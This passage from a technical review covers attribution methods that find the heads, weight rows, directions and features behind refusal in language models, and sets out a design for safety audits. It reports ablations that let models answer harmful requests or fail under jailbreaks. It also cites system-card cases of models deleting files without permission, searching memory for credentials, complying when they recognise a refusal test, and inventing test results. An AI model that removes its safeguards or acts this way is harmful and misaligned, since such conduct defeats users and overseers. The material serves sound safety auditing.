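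None of these figures measures refusal itself. In a separate test, Chu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the whole circuit, including refusal heads and safety neurons, and counted safe replies under an automated jailbreak attack. Removing 1% lowered the share of safe replies from 75% to 2% in Llama-3-8B and from 54% to 40% in Llama-2-7B. Removing 5% in Llama-2-7B lowered it to 16%.

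Chu and colleagues conclude that the circuit's components are not redundant. The test can't establish this, because it removes heads in groups, and a backup may be removed along with the head it backs up. The test also has no random control. Gibberish is unlikely to explain the drop, though, because the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier that often gives incoherent text a low risk score, as Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*.

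Llama-3-8B had both the lowest necessity in the swaps and the steepest fall under attack. These results are compatible because the swaps changed only the detection heads and measured an internal quantity, whereas the attack test removed all three types of component and used prompts that an attacker had already tuned to get an answer.

Strengthening the components raised the average share of safe replies under attack from 43.2% to 69.7%, but strengthening them too much reversed the gain. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 99% with one combination of strengths and 2% with a stronger one. A head's contribution at normal strength therefore doesn't predict its effect at several times that strength.

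Some heads reduce refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it was about to refuse. In reasoning models that often answer harmful requests, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the tokens that end it. To find the heads responsible, they applied the classifier separately to each head's output at those tokens. This amounts to DLA with the classifier's direction in place of the refusal tokens.

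Removing the lowest-scoring heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Two of the models had started at about 32% on plain harmful requests. A direct score suits this search because the heads write at the position where the predicted refusal drops sharply, but it can't identify earlier components that activate those heads.

Yin and colleagues describe their 3% both as a cutoff for choosing heads and as the share of heads chosen, so the size of the group is uncertain. Their main experiments also lack a comparison with random heads. Llama Guard's tendency to rate incoherent text as safe is a bigger problem here, because it would make a damaged model seem safer. Yin and colleagues limited the number of heads they removed because removing larger groups can make the generated text collapse.

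### Weight rows

A weight row is the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output. Setting the row to zero removes its contribution to that output. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used this to test the ranking methods, first on general language ability and then on refusal.

For the language test, they removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, which should do little damage if the ranking is good. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They also checked how repeatable each ranking was by comparing scores from 8 text samples with scores from 128. The table gives five of the seven methods for Llama-3.1-8B.

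| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size times typical input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 |

Guessing uniformly from Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing rows by either of the two most repeatable rankings therefore left a model that predicts text worse than uniform guessing. A row that is very active on every text gets the same high score each time, whether or not the model needs it.

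This weakens one argument for the circuit that Chu and colleagues describe. When they resampled their prompt pairs, the refusal heads they found overlapped by 79% to 97%, which they take as evidence that the circuit is intrinsic to the model. The overlap rules out an accident of the sample, but a flawed method can also select the same wrong heads each time.

Eswar and colleagues also removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked most important. They measure a method's validity by the gap between the perplexity after this removal and the perplexity after removing the rows ranked least important, and relevance propagation has the largest gap. But removing the top-ranked rows ruined the model under every method in the table, with perplexities from about 930,000 to 8.3 million. Differences between ruined models mean little, so the damage from removing the lowest-ranked rows is the more useful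 measure.

For the refusal test, they looked for rows that push the model toward answering, and push harder on harmful prompts than on matched benign ones. They scored the rows with a version of the refusal score that included a penalty to spare rows important for ordinary text. Zeroing the chosen rows should make the model refuse more. They ranked rows on 64 prompt pairs for each of five harm categories, then tested on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

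Before the edit, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful prompts ranged from 2.4% for legal topics to 48.8% for hate. The attribution methods raised refusals on hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched benign prompts. Mean activation lowered refusals in every category, for example from 48.8% to 12.4% on hate.

A ranking method might succeed only because it selects the right layers. To check this, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as relevance propagation had selected.

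| Category | Rows removed | Refusals, chosen rows | Refusals, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The control is convincing evidence that the choice of rows matters as well as the choice of layers. However, the medical and legal figures come from badly damaged models, whose accuracy on school maths fell to about zero. For hate and crime, it fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. The edited models also refused 57% to 88% of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, compared with 30% before editing.

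Integrated gradients and relevance propagation picked very different rows, but both sets produced refusals. In all four models and every category, only 3% to 6% of the rows on either method's top-1% list were on both lists. For random lists, the figure would be 0.5%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal, but they do not claim that any set is necessary.

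Low overlap doesn't by itself prove that the routes are separate. If a signal passes from an early row to a late one, zeroing either row has the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients favoured early layers and relevance propagation favoured late ones, so zeroing the rows each method selected may have interrupted the same route at different points. In Qwen3-8B, both methods favoured early layers and the overlap was just as low, which is better evidence for separate routes.

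Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows "sufficient" if zeroing it produces refusals. This test differs from inserting an activation from a harmful prompt, and it gives little evidence about which rows a model's existing refusals depend on. Their results also give no reason to prefer one attribution method for all models. Integrated gradients performed better in 9 of 10 comparisons in two small Llama models, but the comparisons were evenly split between the methods in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

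In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied which of the weight changes made by chat training cause existing refusals. Their method learns a ranking of these changes by optimising the combined effect of groups of many sizes. They compared it with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples points along the path at random. Both methods used the same objective, based on judged replies.

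For each ranking, the researchers reset the top 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights to their values from before chat training. A score for harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 84.0 with the Matryoshka ranking and to 59.5 with expected gradients. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 74.7% to 71.7% with Matryoshka and to 47.5% with expected gradients. So the gradient ranking found weights that refusal depends on, but also weights that the model needs for other tasks.

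### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The direction is the difference between the models' average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When Arora and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline, the harmful compliance score rose from 2.6 to 68.6. Scores for maths, instruction following and general knowledge stayed within the margin of error.

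Several components can contribute to a single refusal direction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* examines which attention and MLP layers do so in four open-weight models. Steering only 28% to 48% of the earlier components kept 88% to 101% of the effect of steering with the whole direction, and the remaining components mostly failed to produce refusals by themselves. The paper calls this sparse, though that is still a large share of the components. Attention supplied most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts. MLP contributions were more spread out, and some worked against refusal.

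Evidence also conflicts on whether one direction is enough to describe refusal. Eswar and colleagues cite work that found several independent refusal directions, and other work in which a single MLP neuron could produce refusals. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, give a reason not to count each direction as a separate mechanism. They obtained refusal vectors in three ways. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42) but acted through largely the same connections (an overlap of about 90% or more).

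Cheng and colleagues traced these connections by adding or subtracting a refusal vector and scoring how the change spread through later layers. In three models, 8% to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, measured by a logit difference. In Gemma-2-2B, random sets twice that size recovered less than 10%.

They then blocked one kind of effect at a time while the models wrote full replies. The table gives the average loss of steering performance across the three models.

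| What the vector could not change | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Where attention heads attend | 8.8 |
| The information that attention heads copy | 64.0 |
| MLP inputs, directly | 45.2 |

The small loss in the top row supports the use of attribution graphs, which hold attention patterns fixed. But Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token position, so heads could pick it up without changing where they attend. In an ordinary refusal, the signal starts at particular words, and some head has to attend to them. Fixed attention patterns could therefore be a reasonable approximation after the refusal signal has spread but a poor one while the model is still detecting harm.

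### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder represents the residual stream as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Yeo and colleagues compared methods for ranking these features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each method, they suppressed a small set of top-ranked features and counted harmful replies.

Attribution patching over all the features performed poorly. Yeo and colleagues say this is because it measures effects on the first token of the reply, while refusal develops over many tokens. The best method first kept only features that pointed along the refusal direction and then ranked those by attribution patching. The improvement suggests that the gradient scores were useful once the filter had excluded features that merely affect the first token.

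In the same experiments, Yeo and colleagues found a relationship like the one between a gate and its amplifiers. They separated features specific to one kind of harm (harm features) from features that mattered for all kinds (refusal features), which they treat as closer to refusal itself. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random sets a hundred times as large reduced it by 5% and 19%. The probability that the response opened with "I" fell by 0.71 and 0.37, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets. These figures may overstate how much refusal normally depends on the harm features, because the intervention pushed those features below zero instead of just switching them off.

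In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found possible backups for refusal in the same two models. They searched for sets of features whose removal made the models comply with harmful requests, and many features in those sets were inactive on those requests. When they left the inactive features in place and removed only the rest, the number of harmful replies fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama, out of 861 prompts, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should have no effect. Some of these features had become active only after the others were removed, as a backup would.

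Random features were a strong control. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful replies in Llama and five in Gemma.

It's less clear that the inactive features are backups for *detecting* harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active after the removal, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the user's request, so their activity there can't depend on what the user asked. These features may support the model's general tendency to refuse, or their activity may be a side effect of the removal. Yeo and colleagues excluded the start token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. However, strengthening such features at Gemma's start token made it call meditation harmful or illegal, which supports a link to refusal.

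The search also found 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Prakash and colleagues considered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama, because removing more made Llama's replies degenerate. The higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that refusal is more widely spread in Gemma.

### Whole layers in multilingual models

DLA and gradients can give completely different results for the same refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) compared them in two mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP layer with many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. The paper focused on Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages.

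In Sarvam-30B, the scores had the same signs under the methods, with the last layer's experts pushing toward refusal and its attention pushing against it. That attention layer scored −2.0 with DLA and −8.9 with the gradient method. Only the last experts and the final normalisation come after it, so much of its estimated effect must pass through them.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, DLA gave attention scores near zero throughout. The gradient method gave one attention layer a score of −10.2, equal in size to the strongest push toward refusal (+10.2). Seven more layers follow this one, so it could affect refusal indirectly through them. This looks like the kind of false negative that the theory predicts, but the only evidence is that the two scores disagree. Kompella and Mahajan report that weakening the layer barely affected fluency, but they don't report how many refusals it restored.

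In Sarvam-30B, halving the attention layer's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 benign ones. Perplexity rose by 9%. Editing the layer's highest-ranked heads did not raise the refusal rate above the original 3%, although most of those replies reached the length limit before the model committed to an answer.

The effect of a direction also depended on how long the intervention lasted. When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction that marks harmful requests only once, in a middle layer, refusal tokens became more likely for a few layers, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it at every step while the model wrote restored 65% of refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. Measuring only the first token would have missed this effect. It may be specific to models that reason before they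 reply, and Kompella and Mahajan didn't test it in the other model.

The harm direction was nearly the same in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the middle of the network. But the overlap between languages in the experts most associated with harm fell from 0.43 to 0.03 by the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this is why the model can recognise a harmful request in Hindi and still answer it.

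### Why the results differ

A small example explains several of these disagreements. Suppose ten heads each write 0.6 along the refusal direction on a harmful request and nothing on the matching harmless request. The rest of the model contributes 2 toward answering. If someone disguises the harmful request, the ten heads write the same amount as before, but the rest of the model contributes 5.5 toward answering.

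| Intervention | Refusal score, plain request | Refusal score, disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Remove one head | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Remove seven heads | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Remove the direction | −2.0 | −5.5 |

On the plain request, the direction has a necessity of 100%, because removing it deletes all ten contributions. Each head has a necessity of 10% when measured by the score and zero by whether the model most likely refuses. A direction can therefore be necessary when none of the heads that write it is necessary, even if nothing in the model compensates for a missing head.

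On the disguised request, removing any one head makes an answer more likely than a refusal. Frank removed heads on plain harmful requests, while Chu and colleagues counted safe replies under attack, so we should expect larger effects under attack even in the same model. An internal endpoint, such as the output of later heads, would show the loss of 0.6 in both cases.

A small percentage can also be a large group. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million weight rows of the kind that Eswar and colleagues removed, so 1% is nearly 14,000 rows, spread over many layers. One attention head is about 0.1% of the model's heads, but it is a single component in a single layer. Removing 1% of the rows can succeed even if removing one head fails, because thousands of rows can cover many routes to refusal at once.

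Differences between models remain even when the method is the same, as in the swaps by Chu and colleagues.

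## What attribution scores can support in a safety audit

AI developers already use attribution scores to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour in their own models. Most of the published examples concern behaviours other than refusal, but an audit of refusal would follow the same steps: score many components, keep the highest-ranked and test those by intervention.

### Latent attribution at OpenAI

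*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) studies a model that gave inaccurate health information after fine-tuning and also misbehaved on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of replies in which the model answered the same prompt well once and badly once, and looked for learned features that made the bad reply more likely. Their sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features, too many to ablate one by one.

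Each feature has a direction, d, in the activations of a middle layer. For one token of the prompt, let a be the activation there and ā the average activation over many prompts. Let g be the gradient of the reply's loss, which rises as the reply becomes less likely. Then

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

This is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the feature were set to its average value. It works like attribution patching, but uses that average instead of the activation from a second prompt.

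Suppose a feature is 2 above its average, and that raising it by 1 lowers the bad reply's loss by 0.2 and raises the good reply's loss by 0.1. Its attribution is 0.4 for the bad reply and −0.2 for the good reply, and its score for that token is the difference, 0.6. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs.

Both replies follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. This avoids a problem with Frank's pairs, where the change of subject affected how likely the benign answer was. The loss also covers the whole reply instead of its first token. However, the average covers only the prompt's tokens, so a feature that first becomes active during the reply gets no score. An auditor could use the same design to study refusal on any prompt that a model refuses only some of the time.

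The researchers tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model to see whether bad behaviour decreased, and strengthened it in a well-behaved model to see whether bad behaviour increased. GPT-5 graded the replies. Many of the features changed behaviour more than random features typically did.

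A second case study used 148 pairs of replies from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both studies and had the strongest effect when added, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The feature responds to angry political writing, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative".

Two studies compared attribution with a ranking by how much each feature's activation differed between a misaligned model and a well-behaved one. In both, more of the top 100 features chosen by attribution could change behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

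The score estimates the effect of returning a feature to its average, but steering can push the feature far outside its usual range, so it doesn't directly check that estimate. A direct check would set each of the 100 features to its average in turn and measure the change in loss. For the 35 pairs, that would take only about 7,000 runs.

### Features below the cut

A list of 100 contains one in 20,000 of the two million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered only with the features on the attribution list and the comparison list, plus some random features as a control. A feature that ranked 101st on both lists would have gone untested, even if it had a strong effect.

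A related study from the same month, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, tested a much longer list of features. It ranked features by how far their activation fell when fine-tuning made a model misaligned, then strengthened each of the first 1,000 to see whether good behaviour returned. A cut at 100 would have missed seven of the ten most effective features, which ranked 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860 and 950. The one at 950 suggests that the cut at 1,000 may have missed others. The ranking used activations, so these numbers don't measure how often attribution misses features.

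Many of the most effective features restored good behaviour when strengthened in a misaligned model, but suppressing one of them in the original model did little to cause misalignment. OpenAI describes these features as protective. Refusal components could behave the same way, with each able to trigger a refusal without the others. An audit that only removes components would then miss some that could restore refusals after an attack or a bad fine-tuning run.

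### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a model and reports its safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic listed attribution graphs among the tools it had tried when assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports that researchers used gradient attributions "in some cases" to identify causally important features. It doesn't connect those scores to particular findings, so readers can't tell which conclusions depended on them.

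Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead uses a second model to translate activations into short descriptions, and an AI investigator to look for places where the descriptions differ from what the first model wrote. That analysis reports no attribution scores or interventions.

| Model | Finding | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Calm emotions in the model's activations make destructive actions more likely | Steering |
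| Mythos Preview | A feature for unsafe code affects whether the model searches for passwords and keys | Steering in both directions |
| Mythos Preview | Internal signs of being tested affect cooperation with misuse | Suppression, with unrelated directions as a control |
| Mythos Preview | Activations refer to a grader that the model never mentions | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | Activations identify a situation as a test of refusal, yet the model complies | None reported |
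| Mythos 5.1 | Activations mark reported test results as invented | None reported |

Anthropic researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each transcript just before the action and sampled new continuations while steering the model. Steering with directions for calm emotions increased destructive actions, while steering with directions for frustration or caution reduced them. Without steering, directions for calm emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

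The result for unsafe code suggests that gradient scores could miss a feature that has a large effect in both directions. In one session, the model searched another program's memory for credentials it lacked. Suppressing the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, but because the model refused to continue. The rate of searching therefore peaked near the feature's normal level. The slope is zero at a peak, so the feature's gradient score could be close to zero.

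The finding about refusal tests in Mythos 5.1 matters for any behavioural audit, but it's only a description of activations from an early version of the model. Anthropic warns that an earlier version of the tool used to translate these activations can invent details. Even an accurate description wouldn't show that recognising the test caused the model to comply. Researchers could check this by suppressing the recognition signal and sampling the reply again.

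### Four claims and the evidence they need

An audit report has to turn scores into claims about the model, and those claims vary in how much evidence they need.

| Claim | What a score alone supports | How the claim can fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These parts write the refusal" | Most of the claim, if the score is a matched DLA | Later layers erase the output, or other refusal words give another ranking | Several sets of target tokens; a check for erasure |
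| "Refusal depends on this part" | The part is worth testing | Other parts compensate, or the score falls without changing replies | Patching or removal, random controls and generated replies |
| "Nothing else matters" | Nothing | A gate has a low score, or a backup has a score of zero | A random sample of the remaining parts; removal of groups |
| "Fine-tuning left the safeguard intact" | Nothing | Scores stay the same although a backup has failed | Refusal rates and removal tests before and after |

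DLA nearly establishes the claim that certain parts write the refusal, but the claim still has to specify the prompts and the target tokens.

A claim that refusal depends on a component should state the size of the effect and the outcome it was measured on. For the gate with a backup, direct logit attribution (DLA) gave a score of 0.05 and attribution patching gave 4.85, but removing the gate lowered the refusal score by 1.85. An auditor who reported either attribution score as the size of the dependence would be badly wrong.

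A ranking can't show that the low-scoring components don't matter, because it doesn't bound the error in their scores. For instance, the backup in the example scores zero under both methods.

Comparing attribution scores before and after fine-tuning can miss real damage or suggest damage that didn't occur. If fine-tuning destroys only the backup, no score changes, and the auditor can detect the damage only by removing the gate again, which now lowers the refusal score to −2 instead of 1. If fine-tuning instead moves one amplifier's function to a new component, the ranking changes but the model refuses as reliably as before.

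Anthropic found a similar complication in Mythos Preview. The causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, which made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in feature activation. A feature with the same activation before and after an update may affect behaviour differently.

### An order of work for an audit

An auditor should first choose the endpoint and set aside prompts for the final tests, then score components with at least two methods that fail for different reasons. Direct logit attribution (DLA) finds the components that contribute directly to the refusal, and attribution patching can find those that act through other components. The reliability score helps identify some of the gradient estimates that need checking.

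Disagreement between attribution methods about a component is a reason to test it. Eswar and colleagues removed only the weight rows that both integrated gradients and relevance propagation ranked among the least important 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity was 10.7, compared with 98 and 830 when they removed the rows on each method's own list. Some of the improvement may come from removing fewer rows, since the overlap is smaller than either list. Still, it makes sense to give low priority to components that both methods rank low and to patch those they disagree on.

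The auditor should then add possible gates whatever their scores. Good candidates include heads that attend to the dangerous words in a request and heads in the layers where harmful and harmless prompts first become easy to tell apart. Another method, from Frank, is to teach a model a letter-substitution cipher and compare each head's output on plain and encoded versions of the same prompts. This comparison ranked the candidate gate in Qwen3-8B 57th of 1,152 heads, while DLA ranked it 292nd. In Phi-4-mini, the cipher comparison ranked the gate 4th of 768.

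An auditor doesn't need attribution scores for whole layers. Kramár and colleagues suspect that gradient estimates are less accurate for large components and suggest patching those directly. Qwen3-8B has only 36 MLP layers, so an auditor can patch each one.

The auditor then swaps each candidate in both directions, and does the same with random heads from the same layers. Next, the auditor removes the strongest candidates together, and removes each suspected gate along with the components that matter more once it is gone. The auditor also removes random groups of the same size as a control, which Frank's removal of ten heads in Phi-4-mini lacked.

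The next test uses full replies, and its judge shouldn't depend on the words used to choose the components. Eswar and colleagues note that their score and their refusal classifier both respond to phrases that open refusals, so a model that had learned only to begin its replies like refusals could do well on both. They consider this unlikely because their edits also raised refusals on a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm. They say that a judge less tied to fixed phrases would settle the question.

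New prompts should include unusual forms of the same requests. When Frank encoded prompts with a cipher, the models mostly tried to decode them instead of refusing. The gate's necessity, measured inside the model, fell by about 70% in Qwen3-8B and 99% in the other two models. A component that matters for plain requests may therefore have little influence on disguised ones.

Frank also used the cipher to test whether the gate's activation is sufficient to cause refusal. He inserted the activation from the plain request into Phi-4-mini while the model processed the encoded one. An automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 replies, compared with none without the insertion. Removing the same head from plain requests had left 32 of 33 refusals in place, so an auditor who tested only removal would have underestimated the head's ability to cause refusal. In Qwen3-8B the insertion produced no refusals,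 but that model had refused few of the plain prompts.

Frank advises against assuming that the important heads stay in the same place between model generations, so the auditor has to repeat the tests after each model update instead of relying on the heads identified earlier.

### How many components a search could have missed

Random sampling can limit how many important components remain undiscovered. Suppose an auditor patches 300 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, chosen at random, and none has an effect above a chosen threshold. If K heads in the whole model exceed the threshold, the probability that the sample contains none of them is

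(852/1152) × (851/1151) × … with K factors

If a model has nine gate heads, a sample of 300 heads will miss all of them 6.5% of the time. With ten, the chance falls to 4.8%, so an auditor who finds none can rule out ten or more at 95% confidence, but not nine. If the model has only one gate head, the sample will miss it 74% of the time.

| Heads patched at random, none above the threshold | Heads above the threshold that could still exist (95% confidence) |
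|---|---|
| 10 | 297 |
| 100 | 32 |
| 300 | 9 |
| 600 | 4 |
| 900 | 1 |
| 1,095 | 0 |

Frank swapped ten heads in Qwen3-8B, but the first row of the table doesn't apply to them because he chose the heads that ranked highest in an earlier test. If that test was likely to rank an important head high, the ten are more informative than a random sample, but calculating how much more requires knowing how often the ranking fails.

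Sampling is most useful for components with low scores, since the auditor will patch the high-scoring ones anyway. Sampling tests one component at a time, so it doesn't test the joint effects of several, such as a gate and its backup.

For the billions of neurons in a large model, patching individual samples gives little assurance. AtP*, the corrected form of attribution patching, comes with a test that patches random subsets together. Kramár and colleagues first set aside the components with the highest scores. They include each component in a subset with some probability p, patch the whole subset and record the effect. After many rounds, they estimate each component's effect:

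estimated effect = average effect of subsets with the component − average effect of subsets without it

Each run provides information about every component. The statistical test starts by assuming that some component outside the top group has an effect of at least a given size, rather than assuming no effect, and rejects this only if the data are strong enough. The smallest size the test can reject is the upper bound on the effect of any component the ranking missed. In Pythia-12B, the researchers set aside the top 1,024 components and calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. For averages over many prompts, this took much less compute than patching those 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

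The estimate assumes that the effects of patching components roughly add up, but those of the gate and its backup don't. Patching the gate alone lowers the refusal score by 1.85, patching the backup alone does nothing, and patching both lowers it by 4.85. Suppose the subsets are drawn from only these two components, and each includes the gate with probability p. The average drop is then 4.85p when the subset includes the backup and 1.85p when it doesn't, so the backup's estimated effect is the difference, 3p.

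If p is 0.01, the estimate is 0.03 and the backup looks unimportant, but if p is 0.5, the estimate is 1.5 and the backup looks important. Patching larger subsets can therefore reveal joint effects that single patches miss, but in a real model it also disrupts many other components, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a component. Kramár and colleagues found components that mattered only when a particular name appeared and had little effect on average. A head that supports refusals about one kind of harm could be missed in the same way, so an auditor should calculate separate bounds for each kind of request.

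### What to report

Eswar and colleagues propose four items for any study that uses attribution to choose which parts of a model to edit:

- *Sufficiency*: whether editing the chosen parts produces the intended effect.
- *Specificity*: whether random parts in the same layers fail to produce it.
- *Utility cost*: how much the edit harms the model's other abilities.
- *Replication*: whether the result holds in models with other architectures.

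These items suit someone who wants to change a model and needs only one set of rows that works. As Eswar and colleagues acknowledge, the items don't test whether those rows are necessary, and claims about a model's actual mechanism require that test.

An audit of existing refusals also has to test whether components are necessary for refusal, measuring both the refusal score and the refusal rate. Replication across architectures helps judge a method, but an auditor of a single model learns more from testing new prompts and later versions of that model. The audit report should state how many components the auditor scored, how many of those they patched, and how they chose which ones to patch.

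In an invented example, an auditor reports that removing a named head lowered the refusal score by 1.9 on 200 new harmful requests and the refusal rate from 98% to 96%. Removing random heads in the same layer lowered the score by 0.2, and accuracy on ordinary tasks didn't change. The auditor also reports that up to nine untested heads could have an effect above the threshold, and that the audit didn't test groups of more than ten heads. These results are modest, but a reader could check each one and would know which failures the audit might have missed.

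### When a score or a behavioural test is enough

Attribution scores are often the only practical way to begin. Frank estimates that swapping takes about four runs per head for each prompt pair, or 552,960 runs for all of Qwen3-8B's heads on 120 pairs. At ten runs per second, that would take about 15 hours, which would be feasible for a well-equipped auditor. Patching 2.7 billion neurons for a single prompt would take more than eight years at the same speed. For neurons and learned features, the alternative to attribution is usually a ranking that takes less compute, and rankings by activation did worse in both the OpenAI studies and the tests by Eswar and colleagues.

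Kramár and colleagues accept that researchers can skip the test for missed components if missing some would do little harm. If false positives don't matter either, researchers can sometimes skip the patching too. OpenAI's case studies are close to the first situation, because a developer who wants to reduce a bad behaviour needs one feature that works and loses little by overlooking another. In an audit meant to establish that refusals are robust, however, an overlooked component could be the one that fails.

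Many questions about refusal can be answered without finding the components that cause it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on harmful requests, the model gave undesirable replies to single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the results. Tests like these are enough for an auditor who only needs to know whether a new version refuses less. The public version, Fable 5.1, also has classifiers that can block a conversation or pass it to another model, and attribution within the main model can't measure the protection they add.

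Behavioural tests are weaker evidence when a model may recognise that it is being tested, or when other people can change its weights. Even then, an auditor can fine-tune or compress copies of the model and count how many of the original refusals remain. If many are lost, attribution scores can help the developer work out which components the fine-tuning or compression damaged.
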